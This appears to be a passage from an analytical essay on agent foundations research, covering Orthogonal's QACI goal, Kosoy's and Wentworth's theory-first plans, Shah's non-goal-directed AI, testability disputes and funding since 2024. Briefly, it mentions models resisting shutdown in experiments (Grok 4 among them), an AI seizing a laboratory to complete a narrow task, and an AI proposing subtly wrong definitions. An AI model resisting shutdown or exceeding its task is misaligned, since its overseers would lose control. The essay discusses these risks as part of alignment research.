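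QACI shows how this narrows the theory needed. It needs a way to find a string in a model of the world, a counterfactual that replaces the string, good guesses about a sum nobody can evaluate, and a reason for the first AI to trust its successor. It doesn't need a definition of diamonds or happiness. Leake also hoped to hire agent foundations researchers who weren't working on a formal goal, if their results were likely to help with one, as true names might.

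The plan depends on Leake's forecast that current technology will eventually lead to a strong agent that pursues one coherent goal, which its developers will not be able to choose. To choose the goal, they would have to design an AI around it from the start. Leake doubts that the plan would save even a tenth of possible futures, but believes that most of the futures that survive would do so because of it.

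One part of the forecast has weak support. Leake writes that we haven't seen such an agent because people die in the worlds where someone builds an unaligned one, not because it is hard to build. But people would be at least as likely to survive if such agents were very hard to build, so our survival can't be evidence that they are easy to build.

One reader doubted that anyone could compress their own morality into a formula, but QACI's formula only has to identify a person who already has a morality. Another pointed out that people still disagree about the foundations of mathematics, so an AI's understanding of a formula could drift too. This problem is limited because the standard foundations give the same output for any program that finishes. That protects QACI's formula less than it would a single finished calculation, because the formula sums over infinitely many programs.

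A more practical objection is that the plan takes on the hardest problem first. A reader asked Orthogonal to test its methods on corrigibility or diamonds, and argued that a design should do easy things safely before it does hard ones. Orthogonal's researchers replied that diamonds are harder to point to than data, and that a weak AI with QACI's goal should act modestly. Their reply explains why they don't start with diamonds, but they still lack an easier problem on which a mistake would be visible and do little harm.

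Working backwards also requires a correct list of what the goal depends on. Christiano's 2012 formal goal relied on simplicity to pick out a person, but he didn't describe the attack on simplicity priors until 2016. Someone who had worked backwards from the 2012 goal and done only the theory it seemed to need could easily have missed the problem.

### Completing the theory first

Kosoy calls her own candidate, physicalist superimitation, her best guess about how to create aligned AI, but she thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising. When a critic doubted that anyone could "complete" such a theory, she compared it to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. She also mentioned complexity theory, which has many unproved conjectures but defines computational complexity rigorously and determines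 it for many problems.

In the funding application *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy writes that researchers would use the theory to analyse the threats from unaligned agents and to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Her group is studying how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts, how agents can reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can model each other. The second topic includes "traps", which are dangerous events that an agent can't reverse. An AI that is still learning what its user wants could fall into one, so a guarantee about its eventual behaviour wouldn't be enough.

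The critic assumed that any safer design would have to compete with language models within about two years. He expected that by then infra-Bayesianism would be at most a small change to how developers fine-tune those models, one that made them more cautious but lost most of the theorems. Kosoy replied that she doesn't think a safer language-model agent is a viable route to aligned AI. She thinks no method is likely to reduce the risk much in two years, but that we more likely than not have over 15 years.

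Wentworth and Lorell also put theory first. In the original version of *The Plan*, Wentworth wanted to resolve basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. *The Plan − 2023 Version* leaves the choice of goal until later. Once researchers understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret an AI reliably, they would look through its internal concepts for a good target and redirect its search process towards it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) keeps this order.

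Wentworth argues that many plans get stuck on the same problem. Suppose one designer wants the greenhouse controller to aim at live seedlings, and another wants it to aim at whatever the gardener would conclude after reflection. Both need to recognise a concept inside the controller and know that it will keep its meaning. He adds that engineering by trial and error usually works well only where a good theory has already narrowed the search.

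The theory can also be checked before anyone builds a powerful AI, using physical systems such as a box of gas. Each collision in the gas amplifies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules. After a short time, only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, still help to predict what the gas will do. This holds for a superintelligence as well as for a person. Wentworth and Lorell study such systems, and also propose training different neural networks on the same kinds of data to see which concepts they share. Natural latents help to identify the information that matters over long distances, but they don't determine how to represent it or what laws it follows.

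A reader of the 2025 update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, as may the way people's values would change under reflection. The target would then have to be something indirect, like coherent extrapolated volition, which an AI probably wouldn't learn as a concept unless someone taught it. The reader therefore urged Wentworth and Lorell to think much more concretely about the goal.

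Wentworth describes the plan as the middle of a range of possibilities, so losing one target wouldn't make the research useless. But this helps only if the eventual target is made of concepts the theory covers, and studying gases can't show whether it is. Writing candidate goals while developing the theory would show which concepts the theory has to cover.

### Theory without a complete goal

Alex Altair wants a theory of agents but doesn't expect to use it to write a complete goal. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), written when he was an independent researcher, he sees no successful path in which a single AI works out our values and maximises them across the universe. He thinks the best chance is to use less powerful AI as a tool for uploading or improving human minds. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave, and isn't trying to build a provably safe AI.

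He asks whether a powerful optimiser can have an inherently limited domain. He compares optimisation to potential energy, which engineers can contain. If a theory explained how to contain optimisation, designers could build systems that affect only their intended domain, and would need to define that domain but not give a full account of human values.

MIRI took a similar view of its own research. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that the point of solving problems in embedded agency was "deconfusion", rather than direct instructions for building aligned AI. He described deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. In his example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 had trouble explaining why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, or what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. Later mathematicians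 developed better concepts, which students can now learn without being geniuses.

Soares also gives an example from AI, a program that plays Go. It seems unlikely to take over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a board. But it is hard to say exactly what it would mean for a program to reason about the real world. That can't require a model that includes the laws of physics, since ancient people reasoned about the world without knowing them. Soares thought developers would need precise answers to such questions before they could aim powerful optimisation at a task.

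The 2018 update also limits what MIRI hoped to achieve. Some of its researchers thought their new work might eventually help with all the basic problems of alignment, but a footnote defines these as the requirements for getting an AI to perform limited tasks, not everything needed for a fully autonomous AI that carries out coherent extrapolated volition. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes the first agenda's description of value learning as "vital". The later work put limited tasks first, but value learning remained a problem.

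Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty supports this order. He told the interviewer Sam Harris that getting an AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe was already 90% of the work, if not 99%. If so, a perfect statement of human values would leave most of the work undone. Even a limited task can be an unsafe goal, however. An AI told to produce two identical strawberries might take over a laboratory to make sure they matched, so its designers would have to specify what it must leave alone.

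It is also hard to tell whether a confusion has gone away. A commenter on Altair's agenda asked how anyone would know whether the research was making real progress. Another replied that demanding quick feedback could push people towards easy questions, and that Einstein took about ten years to turn his early puzzlement about light into a theory. Altair expected to have enough for a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth. Those dates are useful to a funder, but he might produce a paper without resolving any question about AI.

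### An adequate solution without a formal one

Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) questions the assumption that a superintelligent AI must maximise some utility function over the long term. Many arguments show that an agent with preferences should maximise expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't, but they don't show that an intelligent system must have preferences. A program can select actions without rating their long-term consequences.

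Shah suggests several alternatives. One is an AI that follows requests with common sense, so it lets people give it a new request even if that would interfere with the old one. Another is Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of limited services. For example, one service might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leaving instructions. Neither would need to optimise anything beyond its hour.

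In the comments, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gave three advantages of goal-directed agents. Researchers already have a theory of them, which might one day allow rigorous claims about their safety. They are economically efficient by design, so competition may push developers towards them anyway. They might also avoid some human failings that affect any system involving people, such as having values that manipulation can change.

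Shah mostly agreed, but was optimistic that people could find an "adequate, not-formalized solution". Shah thought a formal one would be better if there were time to develop it, but didn't expect there to be. Shah also argued that a system likely to cause a catastrophe isn't really efficient, though its builders might underestimate the danger.

Dai replied that theory also improves informal thinking, and gave corrigibility as a subject he found confusing. Shah strongly agreed, calling this the biggest drawback of building systems that aren't goal-directed. On the dangers of human failings, Shah suggested that people could always choose to defer to idealised versions of themselves. Dai answered that someone might corrupt them first. Shah accepted that an AI with the goal of deferring to idealised people could solve this, and that it wasn't clear whether the alternatives could.

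Shah objects to formal solutions mainly because of the time they would take. Dai concluded that the two approaches are about equally unpromising, which is a reason to work on both but is not an argument for a formal goal.

### The dispute over testability

Another reason to put little effort into agent foundations is that its theories may never be tested. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, admits that he finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help with his current work. He is trying to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it. He takes the theory of computation as his model, because people worked out much of it before general-purpose computers existed.

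One critic replied that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that we remember the exceptions. The critic suggested that computation may be unusual in having a simple definition, which most everyday concepts lack. Researchers can also observe humans and easily query existing AI models, and the critic found it hard to see why a theory that explains nothing about either should apply to the first dangerous AI. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which concerns energies so high that physicists can't test it.

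Altair answered that by "experiments" he meant things like training neural networks, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He denied that he was studying only idealised superintelligence, and said he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after more than three years, he didn't yet have a theory with claims strong enough to check. The commenter who had mentioned string theory asked to see such predictions once they existed.

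One participant had predicted, apparently correctly, that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences produced by random programs, using only the examples in their prompt and no extra training. This is roughly what Solomonoff induction does. The participant also cited Peter Bloem's finding that models predict text better if they are first trained on similar sequences.

He called this evidence loose, and it concerns prediction rather than agency. A model that has learned many kinds of pattern might do well on such sequences whether or not Solomonoff induction describes how it works. Stronger evidence would be a result that the theory predicts and other explanations of language models don't.

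The complaint is fair for Altair's work as of 2025, but it doesn't apply equally to the whole field. Kirchner tested a measure from the theory of condensation on small language models, and Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have the incomplete preferences that Thornley proposed. Complete formal goals are harder to test, because nobody can observe what an oracle with unlimited computing power would do. Researchers could still test parts of them, for example by checking whether QACI's rule for finding a string picks the right copy in a small simulated world.

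### What the disagreement turns on

The table summarises the order of work each side prefers and how much time it expects or needs.

| | What to work on first | Role of a complete goal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, 2023 | The goal and an AI that can pursue it | Essential | Hoped for significant progress within months to years |
| Kosoy | A theory of agents | Judge proposals once the theory exists | More likely than not over 15 years |
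| Wentworth and Lorell | A theory of abstraction and agency | Choose the target later | Wentworth's median was 10–15 years in the first version of the plan |
| Altair | A theory of optimisation and agents | Not a likely route to success | Expects even small results to take years |
| Shah, 2019 | Systems without a long-term goal | Unnecessary | Too little for a formal solution |

A short deadline doesn't clearly favour starting with the goal, because Orthogonal's plan needs some of the same unfinished theory as Kosoy's, such as a way for one AI to trust the next, and leaving that theory until last doesn't make it quicker to develop. The stronger case is for Shah's approach, or for trying to get more time. Leake wanted Orthogonal's work to be the research that other people's delays were "being bought for".

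If the first dangerous AI will pursue a single coherent goal, someone has to make sure the goal is a good one. If it will be a collection of services or a bundle of habits, it may have no place for a formal goal. Theories of agency would still help determine which description fits, but results that assume a utility function might not apply. Altair's main critic thinks the extent to which real systems behave like agents is perhaps the most important question for the field, and that answering it requires observation as well as proofs.

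A good theory of agents might also help people build more powerful ones. In her application, Kosoy says her research could produce learning algorithms that compete with deep learning and have strong guarantees. She declines to speculate in public about practical versions of infra-Bayesianism because the information could be dangerous. Soares announced in 2018 that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default while it looked for a more transparent alternative to the training methods behind modern AI. He also said that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem and that a paper would eventually follow.

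Secrecy is a problem for a field whose critics already say they can't check its progress, and it makes theory harder to share with the developers who are supposed to use it. Work on the content of a goal is probably less risky to publish, since knowing what a person would conclude doesn't make a machine better at planning. But Orthogonal also wants to design an AI that can pursue any formal goal, and that design would work just as well with a bad goal.

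Yudkowsky compared machine learning to natural selection, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them hundreds of other aims. Christiano replied that nobody was guiding evolution to prevent this, whereas developers can test an AI in situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. He added that they can also use one AI to oversee another that is only slightly more capable. He thought training an AI to accept correction was more like breeding an animal to be docile than like breeding one to care about a precise goal.

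Language models have changed this argument. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso's view that models trained on human writing now understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that they inherit many humanlike motivations from this training. If so, designers don't have to supply all the information about human values, and the lower bounds that Marklund and colleagues proved for a written goal are less of an obstacle.

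However, a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Inheriting humanlike motivations isn't entirely reassuring either, since people's motives include ambition and fear of death. The shutdown experiments are mixed evidence, since instructions nearly eliminated resistance in some models but not in Grok 4. Developers can evidently correct some faults they have noticed and can measure. That is good evidence for Shah's approach at current capability levels, but it doesn't show what a system will do when people can no longer judge its actions.

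The failure of training would not show that a complete formal goal is the answer. A goal like QACI's depends on unfinished theory, so working on the goal alone makes little sense. Much of the theory would be useful without a complete goal, for example in designing quantilizers or agents that accept shutdown. The best reason to keep writing formal goals in the meantime is that doing so exposes gaps in the theory. Trying to define "the person's answer" led Leake and Persson to the problem of choosing between copies, which researchers working on a general theory of agents might have missed.

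### The field since 2024

MIRI says its main focus from 2013 was agent foundations, followed by more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. MIRI's *2024 mission and strategy update* put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humanity should attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds, which is close to Altair's view.

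The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't fund research that would make use of one. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he was glad it existed. MIRI continued to sponsor some other alignment research.

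The researchers then had to find their own funding. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and invited readers to support him through monthly donations. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE as a new home for the team, but it received little funding, and its members mostly kept applying for grants separately.

Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is slightly better off. She and Alexander Appel are its only members, and they spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from sources including MIRI, two funds that support work on AI risk, and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). But Kosoy's appeal for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing.

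ARIA also supports Dovetail, a research group that Altair helps to lead. Dovetail took four of 14 applicants for its first fellowship, and Altair wished there had been more money for others. Dovetail (2025) then used an ARIA grant to offer ten-week fellowships, extendable to a year, in a team of roughly four to six. It recruited again in 2026, and Oxford's Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the posts to mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, extended a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. According to Dovetail's announcement of his talk, the new version covers agents that act at random and worlds they can only partly observe.

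*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) invited applications in December 2025 for the third conference in a series, planned for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. Iliad, the organiser, listed six topics, which did not include how to specify a goal. They were decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality (the study of the best an agent can do with limited computing power).

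Matthias Dellago, one of the organisers, is also helping to start a group called AIXI Labs. Dellago writes that it will use the theory behind AIXI to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop safeguards. So the field has survived MIRI's withdrawal, but its funding is small and much of it comes from a single government agency. Most of the new activity is on theories of agency without a complete formal goal.

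### Help from AI that proves theorems

A field this small could gain a great deal from AI. In March 2026, someone posted the question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* on LessWrong. A colleague of David Lorell replied that Lorell tried to hand work to a language model at least once a day. According to the reply, the models were best at finding known results, and could occasionally combine a few into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

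In later replies about newer models, one person had noticed no significant difference but hadn't tested them much. Another was still testing them and found them better at what earlier models already did fairly well. Coding had improved more, and Anthropic's Claude Code could quickly write simple tests of the researchers' ideas. This makes it harder to justify postponing every experiment until the theory is finished.

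AI systems have since proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so finding a proof should no longer be the main obstacle when someone can state the problem exactly. Agent foundations has some problems that can be stated this way. For example, nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce the sequences on which it fails to learn, or whether a fast algorithm can achieve Appel and Kosoy's improved regret bound. A weaker version of Kosoy's conjecture about when behaviour determines a utility function might also be suitable for AI systems to attempt.

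Other problems don't yet have an exact statement. For example, an AI can't prove that functional decision theory does best in every fair problem until someone defines "fair". Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) reports a similar claim from First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

Proofs can still help people find definitions by showing what a proposed definition implies. An AI could check every new proposal for surprises like the five-and-ten problem. It might also have caught the apparent mistake in Leake and Persson's formula for the future of a world. A researcher who gets an answer in an hour instead of a month can try many more definitions.

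AI may already be contributing to more than proofs. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), posted on LessWrong in October, models a person whose present and future selves work against each other. It introduces new kinds of equilibrium based on whether a player would gain by changing a single move. The author says that AI helped substantially with the mathematics.

But a definition is harder to check than a proof. A computer can verify every step of a proof from an untrusted AI, but it can't verify that a formula for "what this person would conclude" means what its readers think it means. An AI with aims of its own could propose a formula that was subtly wrong. Wentworth expects to need help from AI if time is short, but thinks the limit will then be people's ability to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. He and Lorell therefore plan to keep doing the foundational work themselves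 until very late.
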